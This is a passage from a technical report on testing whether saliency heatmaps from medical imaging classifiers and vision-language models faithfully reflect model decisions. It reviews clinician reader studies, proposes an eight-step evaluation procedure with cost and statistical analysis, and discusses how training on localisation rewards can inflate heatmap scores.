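Whether approval is evidence of faithfulness depends on what the unfaithful heatmaps would have looked like. With $F$ for a faithful heatmap, $\bar F$ for an unfaithful one and $A$ for approval, Bayes' rule gives

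$$\frac{P(F\mid A)}{P(\bar F\mid A)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\bar F)}\times\frac{P(A\mid F)}{P(A\mid \bar F)}$$

The last fraction is the factor by which approval should multiply the odds that a heatmap is faithful. Suppose a model relies on the lesion in 70 of 100 cases and on a metal marker in the other 30. Clinicians would then approve about 70 of 100 faithful heatmaps, the ones that highlight the lesion. If an unfaithful method always coloured the usual site of the disease, they might approve 90 of its heatmaps. The fraction would be 70/90 = 0.78, so approval would make it slightly less likely that a heatmap is faithful. If the unfaithful method coloured random areas instead and clinicians approved only 5 of its heatmaps, the fraction would be 70/5 = 14, and approval would be good evidence that a heatmap is faithful.

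These numbers are invented, but real heatmaps often resemble the first case. The average mask that Arun and colleagues made from other patients' outlines would probably look acceptable on many X-rays. Clinicians' approval of a heatmap therefore means little until they have also rated control heatmaps, such as heatmaps from other patients with the same finding.

Some researchers distinguish experts' approval of a heatmap from its faithfulness to the model. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, experts reported more trust after seeing the heatmaps in 86.7% of evaluations, but the paper cautions that agreement with experts cannot show that Grad-CAM reflects the network's decision process. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because users need to understand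 how a decision was made, not to be persuaded that it is right. This seems correct for a heatmap presented as an explanation, but not for one meant only to show where the lesion is.

### Heatmaps that openly showed the bias

The best-known experiment on diagnosis, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), tested whether heatmaps keep a bad model from misleading clinicians. It included 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant reviewed up to nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

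The first two cases had no model predictions and served as a baseline. The next six included predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with these predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biases, in which the model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. To make the heatmaps for this model, the team trained a network to predict age and presented it to the clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. The heatmaps highlighted the bones, whose density changes with age, rather than the lungs. Such a heatmap is implausible but probably faithful, like the one that marks the metal letter.

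Baseline accuracy was 73.0% (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table gives the change from it in percentage points.

| | Predictions alone | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of accuracy (interval −2.7 to 7.2), which is not statistically significant. They fell well short of recovering all the lost accuracy, but they may have helped, since the upper end of the interval is about two thirds of the loss. With the standard model, heatmaps added about 1.5 points, but the two intervals overlap so much that this could easily be chance.

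Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that the team had meant these heatmaps to be obviously wrong and expected the clinicians to notice. The same article reports that the biased predictions did harm mainly by lowering specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have.

The participants were not radiologists, and their median age was 34. They may not have known how to read a heatmap, and their answers to a web survey did not affect any patient's care. Radiologists might do better. But hospital doctors who don't specialise in imaging are among the people most likely to rely on such software, so their results still matter.

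### A vision-language model with heatmaps, text or both

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, ran a similar experiment with a VLM. Its image network suggested a finding on a chest X-ray, and its text network generated a short justification. The heatmaps were Grad-CAM maps of the image network. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students trained to read chest X-rays, most of whom did not specialise in radiology. Each participant judged whether the suggested finding was present in 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four kinds of support. The researchers chose cases so that the suggestion was right 70% of the time.

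| Support, besides the suggested finding | Average preference rank (1 is best) | Ranked last by | Seconds per X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 2.2% | 42.8 |
| Text and heatmap | 2.05 | 8.9% | 43.1 |
| Nothing | 2.98 | 47.8% | 36.0 |
| Heatmap | 3.11 | 41.1% | 39.6 |

The participants believed they were using four different models. They judged the one with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both were equally accurate by design. Over all cases, the kind of support made no significant difference to the participants' own accuracy.

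The differences appeared when the researchers separated right suggestions from wrong ones. When the suggestion was wrong, participants were less accurate with text explanations, the type they liked best, than with heatmaps (by 6.2 points) or with both together (by 7.3 points).

Three radiologists had also rated how clinically correct each explanation was. Explanations helped when right suggestions came with good explanations and wrong suggestions came with poor ones. In those cases, accuracy with text and heatmap together was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation and 4.5 points higher than with the heatmap alone, so the heatmap alone added about 1.8 points. When the quality of the explanation didn't match whether the suggestion was right, accuracy with heatmaps fell by 4.9 points.

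Kayser and colleagues conclude that this match is critical, but a clinician can't check for it without already knowing whether the suggestion is right. The comparison over all cases is more relevant to a hospital deciding whether to turn heatmaps on, and in that comparison the benefits and harms cancelled out. The exact balance also depends on the mix of cases, which the researchers selected to cover good and bad explanations about equally.

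Some of the harmful cases were wrong suggestions with convincing explanations, and better attribution methods won't prevent these. If something in the chest resembles disease, a faithful heatmap would mark it, and a clinician might well take that as confirmation. Chapagai and colleagues describe confident false alarms of this kind.

Advice with a text explanation can make radiologists more accurate. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with CT or MRI images. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4, an older multimodal model, were 12.2 points more accurate than those without help (interval 5.3 to 19.2). Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses gained 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0), and they often followed the first item when it was wrong.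 Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with it and 75% with its standard output. In cases where all formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. The experiment included no heatmaps, so it doesn't show whether text explanations work better than heatmaps.

### Favourable results and their comparisons

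Some reader studies report large benefits from heatmaps. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, a drop from about 30 errors to one, and they read about 25% faster. But they had already seen every image once before they saw the heatmaps, which could explain the faster reading and some of the gain in accuracy. A heatmap that marks a tumour also reveals the model's prediction, which might have helped just as much on its own. Jabbour and colleagues avoided both problems by showing the predictions to everyone and the heatmaps to a random half.

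Clinicians sometimes also receive a rule for using heatmaps. In the breast ultrasound study *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning*, researchers told radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if the heat lay beyond the edges of the tumour or the map was mostly blue. They had noticed such differences between the model's correct and incorrect cases. Such a rule makes heatmaps more useful, but a hospital would have to check it on its own patients. Chapagai and colleagues report that a similar rule for chest X-rays, based on heat inside the chest, was little better than guessing. Blue is also a poor guide if the software rescales each heatmap, because one small, intense spot then leaves the rest of the map blue.

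*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heatmaps and other attribution methods more often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations based on similar example images or on medical concepts did better on both in several studies. The reviewers described the evidence as fragile and rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. The rating by one radiologist, the myopathy study and the CT study would all be rated high-risk by that standard.

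### Useful to developers, risky at the bedside

The case for heatmaps is much stronger before a model reaches patients. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* cites work by DeGrave and colleagues on models that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays but relied on side markers, annotations and the borders of the image. DeGrave and colleagues recommended using explanation methods on every medical AI system before clinical use.

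A developer can look at hundreds of heatmaps, notice that they keep highlighting the same corner, then cover the marker there and rerun the model to see whether its answers change. If the heatmap was wrong, the developer has wasted an experiment. A clinician sees one heatmap for one patient and can't run such a test, so a misleading heatmap may lead them to give the wrong treatment. Jabbour wants researchers to find biased behaviour before deployment instead of leaving it to clinicians.

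Heatmaps can mislead developers too. They are good at exposing shortcuts confined to one part of the image, such as a marker or a chest drain, but can miss those that are more spread out. Jenna Wiens, who co-led the study of biased models, gives the example of a model that has learned to associate being female with a lower risk of heart failure. Signs of a patient's sex are spread over the chest, so the heatmap could highlight an area near the heart without looking suspicious. Comparing the model's errors in women and men would be a better way to find that bias. *Developing and Validating Multi-Modal Models for Mortality Prediction in COVID-19 Patients* also argues that looking at Grad-CAM images is not rigorous enough for most clinical applications. Developers have good reason to run experiments even when the heatmaps look reassuring, not only when one looks suspicious.

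Anyone who wants to display heatmaps at the bedside should have to show that they help. The randomised comparisons found no clear overall gain in accuracy from heatmaps alone, and participants in the VLM study took 3.6 seconds longer per X-ray with them. The software's confidence is probably a better guide than a heatmap to when clinicians should doubt it, as the neurosurgeons thought and as Chapagai and colleagues measured on chest X-rays. But clinicians' preferences alone wouldn't justify showing confidence, given how much participants in the VLM study liked the text that misled them.

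## A procedure that can be repeated on new models

A tester needs at least an image, a prompt and a target score to assess a new model's heatmaps. These are enough to make an occlusion map and run a perturbation test, since both involve hiding parts of the image, rerunning the model and recording how the score changes. Some of the steps below also need a lesion outline, and one needs the model's weights. The eight steps come from published studies, but the combination is this report's own, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

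### The eight steps

| Step | Input | Computation | Control | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the question and target score | Image, exact wording, answer format | Target score on the unchanged image | The same request several times | The score varies as much between repeats as between patients |
| 2. Check image use | Blank image; image with the lesion erased | Change in score and answer | The same edit away from the lesion; other patients' images | The score ignores which image the model receives |
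| 3. Make heatmaps | Image, question, target score | Occlusion or RISE, plus the heatmap the software displays | A second occlusion map with another fill | The two occlusion maps are unrelated |
| 4. Swap the prompt and randomise the weights | A question about another finding; a copy of the model with random weights | Similarity to the first heatmap | A paraphrase; a map of pure noise | Drop a method whose heatmap hardly changes |
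| 5. Score localisation | Radiologist's outline | Share of heat inside the outline | Shifted outline; average mask | Never on this step alone, since a miss may reveal a shortcut |
| 6. Run a perturbation test | Patches ranked by heat | Deletion and insertion areas with two fills | Random order; another patient's heatmap | Drop a method that doesn't beat both controls |
| 7. Repeat with rewording and mild noise | Paraphrase; slightly noisy copy of the image | Change in heatmap and in score | The unchanged request, run twice | Don't show single heatmaps that move while the score stays the same |
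| 8. Run the code on a classifier | An ordinary X-ray classifier | Steps 3 to 6 | A planted mark in a known place | If the classifier fails too, draw no conclusion about the new model |

The first two steps take about ten model runs per image, compared with 256 for one occlusion map on a 16 × 16 grid, and they can end the assessment early. They also prevent serious misreadings. Without them, a reader of the July 2026 audit could rank LLaVA-RAD first because of its positive correlation, although the model barely uses the image.

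The localisation test comes before the perturbation test only because it needs no further model runs. A heatmap shouldn't be shown to clinicians just because it localises well. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) showed brain tumour heatmaps to six neurosurgeons, who tended to assume that the maps reflected the model's decision exactly. The neurosurgeons accepted or rejected the model's suggestion depending on whether the highlighted area made sense. The researchers conclude that tests of faithfulness should come before tests of plausibility.

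The classifier is tested last because that test needs the finished code. Until the classifier has passed, a failure in the earlier steps doesn't count against the new model. An ordinary X-ray classifier is an imperfect control because nobody knows exactly what it relies on. The tester can solve this by fine-tuning a copy to detect a small mark pasted at random positions, so that the right place for the heat is known in every image.

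The tester should write down all settings before seeing any results. Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, describe a localisation score as the product of five choices:

$$\mathcal{C} = (e, g, m, v, \tau)$$

Here $e$ is the attribution method, $g$ the form of the reference region (an outline, its border, a box or a point), $m$ the measure, $v$ whether the measure uses the heat values or only a yes-or-no map, and $\tau$ the threshold for that map. They tested combinations of these choices on artificial shapes and medical scans, in two and three dimensions, and found that the choices affected the results. Adding more measures doesn't always add evidence. Two of the five in their study are the share of heat inside the reference region and the share outside it, which always add up to one, so either one determines the other.

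### One invented case

Suppose a hospital is considering an open generative VLM that displays an attention map with each answer. The tester starts with a chest X-ray showing a nodule in the right lung and asks, "Is there a nodule in this X-ray?" The numbers in this example are invented.

The target score is the margin between "yes" and "no". It is 2.4 on the original image and varies by less than 0.05 over five identical requests. On a blank image it is −0.5. When the tester erases the nodule, the score falls to −0.9, while the same edit in the left lung leaves it at 2.2. The model's answer therefore depended on the nodule, and a faithful heatmap should mark it.

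The tester makes one occlusion map with grey fill and another with blur. The two maps have a correlation of 0.64, so even a perfect heatmap could be expected to correlate at only about 0.8 with either. The tester then runs the grey version and the attention map through the remaining tests. The perturbation test uses blur and the scan's minimum brightness, because reusing grey would favour the occlusion map.

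| Measurement | Occlusion map | Attention map |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the map for a paraphrase | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Similarity to the map for "Is the heart enlarged?" | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Similarity to the map after randomising the weights | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Share of heat inside the nodule's outline | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Share inside the shifted outline | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Deletion area with blur (random order: 0.64) | 0.41 | 0.66 |
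| Deletion area with minimum brightness (random order: 0.60) | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Similarity to the map for a slightly noisy copy | 0.85 | 0.97 |

An average mask from other patients has 0.03 of its heat inside the outline, so the occlusion map also does better than a guess based on where nodules usually occur. The attention map passes only the randomisation test. It changes less than the occlusion map when the question is reworded or noise is added, but it changes just as little when the question is about a different organ.

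Finally, the tester runs the code on a transformer classifier fine-tuned to detect a pasted white square. The occlusion map peaks on the square in 98 of 100 images, and the attention map does so in 90. The code can therefore give a good attention map a high score, so the attention map's failure on the VLM is real. If the pattern held over a few hundred X-rays, the hospital could reasonably keep the occlusion map but should switch off the attention map.

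Other patterns lead to other conclusions.

| Pattern | What the tester may conclude |
|---|---|
| The score is the same with a blank image or another patient's X-ray | The answer comes from the text, so no heatmap can explain it by pointing at the image |
| The image matters, but erasing the lesion changes the score no more than the control edit does | The model probably relies on something else, or the erasure left traces of the lesion |
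| The lesion matters, and the heatmap misses it and loses to a random order | The attribution method fails on this model |
| The heatmap misses the lesion but beats a random order | The model may rely on a shortcut; edit the highlighted area to find out |
| The heatmap marks the lesion but does no better than a random order | The heatmap is plausible but not shown to be faithful; check for duplicate evidence, such as disease in the other lung |
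| The heatmap passes on average but moves with the wording while the score stays the same | It may describe the model's general habits, but it is unreliable for a single patient |
| The classifier with the planted mark fails as well | The code or the test is at fault |
| Everything passes | The heatmap marks evidence that this model uses for this question on this kind of image |

Even the last result doesn't show that the model's answers are right or that clinicians diagnose better with the heatmap. The hospital would need an accuracy test and a reader study for that.

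### What it costs

The number of model runs depends mainly on the occlusion maps. The estimate below assumes a 16 × 16 grid, with patches hidden or restored in steps of 5%. The perturbation test compares eight patch orders: one from each of two heatmaps, one from another patient's heatmap and five random orders.

| Part of the procedure | Runs per X-ray |
|---|---|
| Target score, five repeats | 5 |
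| Blank image, two edits, two other patients' X-rays | 5 |
| Occlusion maps with two fills | 512 |
| Maps for a paraphrase and for another finding | 512 |
| Map with random weights | 256 |
| Deletion and insertion: 8 orders × 2 fills × 2 tests × 20 stages | 640 |
| Map for a noisy copy | 256 |
| Total | 2,186 |

The rewording step reuses the map made for the paraphrase. With 200 X-rays, the total is 437,200 runs, or about 12 hours at ten runs a second. If the tester makes the extra maps (for the swapped prompts, random weights and noise) for only 50 of the X-rays, the total falls to 283,600 runs, or about 8 hours. The classifier needs a similar number of runs, but it is usually much smaller and faster.

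### Telling a result from luck

Comparisons should be paired, because some X-rays are easier than others for every heatmap. For each patient $i$, the tester subtracts the control's score from the heatmap's:

$$d_i = s(\text{heatmap}_i) - s(\text{control}_i)$$

To get a bootstrap interval for the average of these differences, the tester draws patients from the test set with replacement until the sample is as large as the test set, then recalculates the average. The tester repeats this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Sadanandan and Behzadan used 2,000 repetitions, as did Gurram and colleagues.

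If the average lead over the shifted outline is 0.05 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20, then 200 patients give an interval of about 0.02 to 0.08. By the usual formula, detecting a lead of this size with 80% probability takes about 125 patients:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.20}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 125$$

Each draw must sample patients rather than images, because two X-rays of one person are not independent evidence. Gurram and colleagues kept all the edited versions of a case together in each draw, and for colonoscopy they sampled whole videos.

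Testing many findings makes it likely that at least one will pass by chance, so the thresholds need a correction. The audit used the Holm method for its ten findings. This method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in order with 0.05/10, 0.05/9, 0.05/8 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. If the three smallest are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.02, the first two pass and the third fails because its threshold is 0.00625.

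Rare findings may be impossible to test. A paired permutation test swaps the labels "heatmap" and "control" at random for each patient and counts how often the heatmap's lead over the control is at least as large as the real one. With eight patients there are only 256 ways to assign the labels, so a two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/256, or about 0.008. With one patient it is always 1. In the audit, MedGemma's best heatmaps failed to reach significance on two findings, one with eight cases and the other with one. More X-rays would be needed to tell whether the heatmaps are bad at those findings.

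The number of bootstrap draws can also be too small. Gurram and colleagues made 27 primary comparisons and divided 0.05 by 27, which gives a significance threshold of 0.0019. The smallest p-value above zero that 2,000 draws can produce is 0.001, so they based their main conclusions on the intervals rather than on p-values.

### Three kinds of access

| | Dual-encoder model | Open generative VLM | Commercial model behind an interface |
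|---|---|---|---|
| Target score | Difference between two sentences' similarities | Margin between "yes" and "no" | Log-probability, or the share of "yes" in repeated answers |
| Heatmap that needs no internals | Occlusion | Occlusion or RISE | Occlusion of a few large regions |
| Cost of swapping the prompt | Almost nothing, with stored image vectors | A new set of runs | A new set of paid requests |
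| Randomising the weights | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| Hiding by attention masking | If the image network is a transformer | Usually possible | Impossible |

With a dual-encoder model, the randomisation test should include the image network, since new text vectors alone would change the heatmap.

Commercial models are harder to test. If the interface returns probabilities for the possible answers, occlusion still works. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams* (2025) used this approach on multiple-choice questions with pictures. It moved a black square of 56 × 56 pixels across each picture in steps of 28 pixels and recorded the fall in the log-probability of the chosen answer:

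$$\delta_k = \log \frac{p(a \mid x, q)}{p(a \mid x_k, q)}$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $q$ is the question, $a$ is the chosen answer, and $x_k$ is the picture with the square at its $k$-th position. An image 224 pixels wide would need only 49 positions. For X-rays, the square would need a fill other than black, because black looks like air.

But many newer commercial models don't return log-probabilities. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message that appears when someone requests them from a reasoning model. On Google's forum, a user reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash don't return them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

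The tester can then ask the same question many times and count the answers. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a study of protecting exercises against AI cheating, uses this fallback with an exact (Clopper–Pearson) bound. If a model answers "yes" 18 times out of 20 on the original X-ray and 11 times out of 20 with a region hidden, the exact 95% intervals for the rate of "yes" answers are 68% to 99% and 32% to 77%. The region probably matters, but the size of its effect is very uncertain. Repeating the question 20 times for each of 256 patches would take 5,120 requests per X-ray. Hiding about a dozen anatomical regions instead is more practical, since it takes about 240.

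Counting also misses changes in the margin when one answer is already very likely. If hiding a region lowers the margin from 7 to 5, the probability of "yes" falls only from 99.9% to 99.3%, and 20 repeats will almost never reveal the drop. A flat heatmap made from counted answers is therefore weak evidence that no region matters.

Repeating requests matters even when the interface returns log-probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains that identical requests can give different values because the provider processes them alongside other users' requests and on different hardware. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero doesn't fix this. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different texts.

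Some services don't apply the requested temperature setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's interface rejected a temperature setting for reasoning models, while OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, accepted the request but returned an answer generated at the model's default temperature. A tester could therefore log a temperature of zero that the model never used. The log should also include the date and the exact model version, because the provider may replace the model between two steps of the assessment.

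Commercial models may also respond to a blank image by asking for a better one, as they did in the study by Gurram and colleagues. The tester should count such replies separately from "no", and rely more on the erased lesion and its control edit.

### Scans with many slices

Occlusion takes longer on a 3D scan because there are more blocks to hide. A 16 × 16 × 16 grid has 4,096 blocks, and even an 8 × 8 × 8 grid has 512. Jin and colleagues needed an average of 989 seconds to compute one 3D occlusion map of a brain scan, compared with 0.6 seconds for Grad-CAM. At that rate, occlusion maps for 100 scans take more than 27 hours. A faster approach is to hide thick slabs of the scan first and then smaller blocks within the slabs that mattered, although this can miss evidence that appears in two slabs.

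The choice between boxes and outlines also matters more in 3D. A circle fills 79% of the smallest square around it, but a sphere fills only 52% of the smallest cube around it. A heatmap that spreads evenly through the box of a round tumour would therefore have about half its heat outside the tumour.

Models that process a scan slice by slice need a check on how they combine the slices. In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, the two pure attention methods produced a map for each slice, which the researchers weighted by the attention the second transformer gave to that slice. If those weights were wrong, the overall explanation could be wrong even if the map within each slice was good. Hiding whole slices in order of their weight would test the weights separately.

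General VLMs receive a scan as a series of pictures, and their answers can depend on the order of those pictures. Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, gave four VLMs brain MRI scans from 90 patients, half with glioblastoma and half with tumours that had spread from elsewhere. Reversing the slice order changed GPT-5.4's answer for 5.6% of patients on contrast-enhanced scans and MedGemma-27B's answer for 48.9% on T2 scans. Swapping the order in which the prompt named the two diagnoses changed up to 67.8% of MedGemma's answers.

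The tester should therefore fix the order of the slices and answer options in step 1 and repeat a sample with both orders reversed. Running the unchanged request twice gives the baseline, since hosted models can give different answers to the same input.

Khoramfar and colleagues also removed every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it. The models still gave a definite diagnosis in up to 76.1% of cases, although the prompt allowed them to answer "unsure". This is a useful way to test whether a model uses the images in a 3D scan. The matched control would be to remove the same number of slices without tumour.

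### Scans with several sequences

An MRI examination usually includes several sequences, separate scans of the same anatomy with different settings, so a heatmap can mark the right place on the wrong sequence. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2021) studied this problem in *One Map Does Not Fit All*. They used networks that classify gliomas, a type of brain tumour, as low or high grade from four sequences: T1, T1 with contrast agent (T1C), T2 and FLAIR. A neurosurgeon told the researchers that 90% of the time spent reading such scans goes to T1C.

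They measured each sequence's importance with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. It averages how much accuracy rises when the network receives sequence $m$ in addition to a set $c$ of others:

$$\varphi_m = \sum_{c} \frac{|c|!\,(M-|c|-1)!}{M!}\,\big(v(c \cup \{m\}) - v(c)\big)$$

$M$ is the number of sequences and $v(c)$ is the accuracy when all sequences outside $c$ are set to zero. Suppose there are only two sequences, and accuracy is 50% with neither, 80% with T1C alone, 70% with FLAIR alone and 90% with both. Adding T1C raises accuracy by 30 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.25. FLAIR's value, calculated the same way, is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.40, the full rise from 50% to 90%. With four sequences there are 16 combinations, so each scan needs 16 runs.

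Jin and colleagues trained five versions of the network and tested each on a different fifth of the patients.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Network 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.03 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| T1C | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| T2 | −0.04 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| FLAIR | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy with all four | 90.5% | 90.5% | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.4% |

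Four of the networks relied most on T1C and then on FLAIR, as the neurosurgeon would. The values for network 3 are close to zero, and the researchers suggest that it was poorly trained.

Much of the difference comes from how the values are calculated. The four values add up to the accuracy with all sequences minus the accuracy on a blank scan. For network 1 they add up to 0.70, so its accuracy on blank scans must have been about 20%, which is the share of low-grade tumours in the collection. By the same calculation, network 3's accuracy on blank scans was about 80%, the share of high-grade tumours. Evidently network 1 classified blank scans as low-grade and network 3 classified them as high-grade. Network 3 is indeed weak, since always answering "high grade" would have been nearly as accurate. But even a network with 90% accuracy would have had a total of only about 0.1 if it had classified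 blank scans as high-grade. Averaging the accuracy for low-grade and high-grade tumours would remove this effect, because any constant answer then scores 50%.

To score a heatmap, Jin and colleagues take the share of heat inside the tumour outline on each sequence and weight it by that sequence's importance:

$$\text{MSFI} = \frac{\sum_m \varphi_m \times \text{share of heat inside the outline on sequence } m}{\sum_m \varphi_m}$$

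For this score, they recalculated the importances by blanking only the tumour on each sequence. The best of 16 heatmap methods averaged around 0.5, with scores for individual scans ranging from 0 to 1. Grad-CAM averaged 0.04. It produces a single map for all four sequences, so it can't show which sequence mattered.

They also built artificial scans where the right answer was known. The tumour's shape always matched the label on T1C and matched it 70% of the time on FLAIR. When the two sequences disagreed, the trained network followed T1C at least 99% of the time, so a faithful heatmap should mark the tumour on T1C. The best method, guided backpropagation, scored 0.49, and most of the others scored below 0.25.

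Jin and colleagues regard these scores as poor, but neither experiment compares them with the tumour's share of the image. If a tumour fills 5% of a slice, evenly spread heat would score 0.05. A score of 0.49 would be almost ten times that, while the scores of 0.02 to 0.05 that several methods received would be no better than chance.

For a multi-sequence scan, the tester should also measure each sequence's importance before making heatmaps, and should hide regions on one sequence at a time. With four sequences and an 8 × 8 × 8 grid, hiding each region in turn takes 2,048 runs per scan.

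### When developers train for the test

A test loses value once developers train models to pass it. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a general VLM with a reward for heatmaps that agree with human annotations. The reward had three parts: one for a correct answer, one for the right format, and one equal to the share of heat inside a box drawn around the relevant part of the picture. The paper then used that same share, along with the hit rate, to evaluate the heatmaps on test pictures.

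| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Heat inside the box | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.3% | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuned on worked examples | 23.7% | 29.0% |
| Reinforcement learning without the heatmap reward | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with the heatmap reward | 30.1% | 38.6% |

More than half of the improvement came without the heatmap reward. The reward added 4.8 points to the share of heat and 6.1 to the hit rate. It also seems to have made the model somewhat better at its task, since average accuracy on nine sets of questions was 1.5% higher with it.

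None of this shows that the new heatmaps are more faithful. The heatmap counts only the direct contribution of each image token to the words of the answer. Information from outside the box can still reach the answer by mixing into tokens inside the box or into the words of the question. Training could therefore move the heat into the box while the model still uses the background. In their main faithfulness experiment, Gong and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on the original 3B model, before this training, and did not compare the results with a random order. Running the same tests on the 7B model trained with and without the heatmap reward would show whether the reward improved faithfulness.

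Developers can also raise or lower a localisation score. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) describes fine-tuning models so that their heatmaps either match or avoid a human-drawn mask. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that using heatmaps in training doesn't replace tests of faithfulness.

Counterfactual edits have the same weakness. Training MedScope-4B on edited images had brought no advantage on unedited colonoscopy frames, so Gurram and colleagues trained another version on both edited and unedited images. Its gap between polyp-free and polyp frames was 0.612 at a hospital not included in its training, compared with 0.243 for the first version on a different set of frames. But on a new set of edited images, it reported 22.0% of the erased lesions, compared with 8.3% for the first version. The version that did better on edited images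 was therefore not necessarily better on real ones.

A tester should ask the developer whether training used heatmaps, boxes or edited images. If training rewarded the model for producing heatmaps that matched boxes, localisation scores are no longer good evidence, and the tester should give more weight to the perturbation test. To make the tests harder to train for, the tester can also erase lesions with a different editing program and keep some annotated X-rays private. Unedited scans of the same patient before and after a lesion appeared would be harder still to train for, because they contain no traces of editing.
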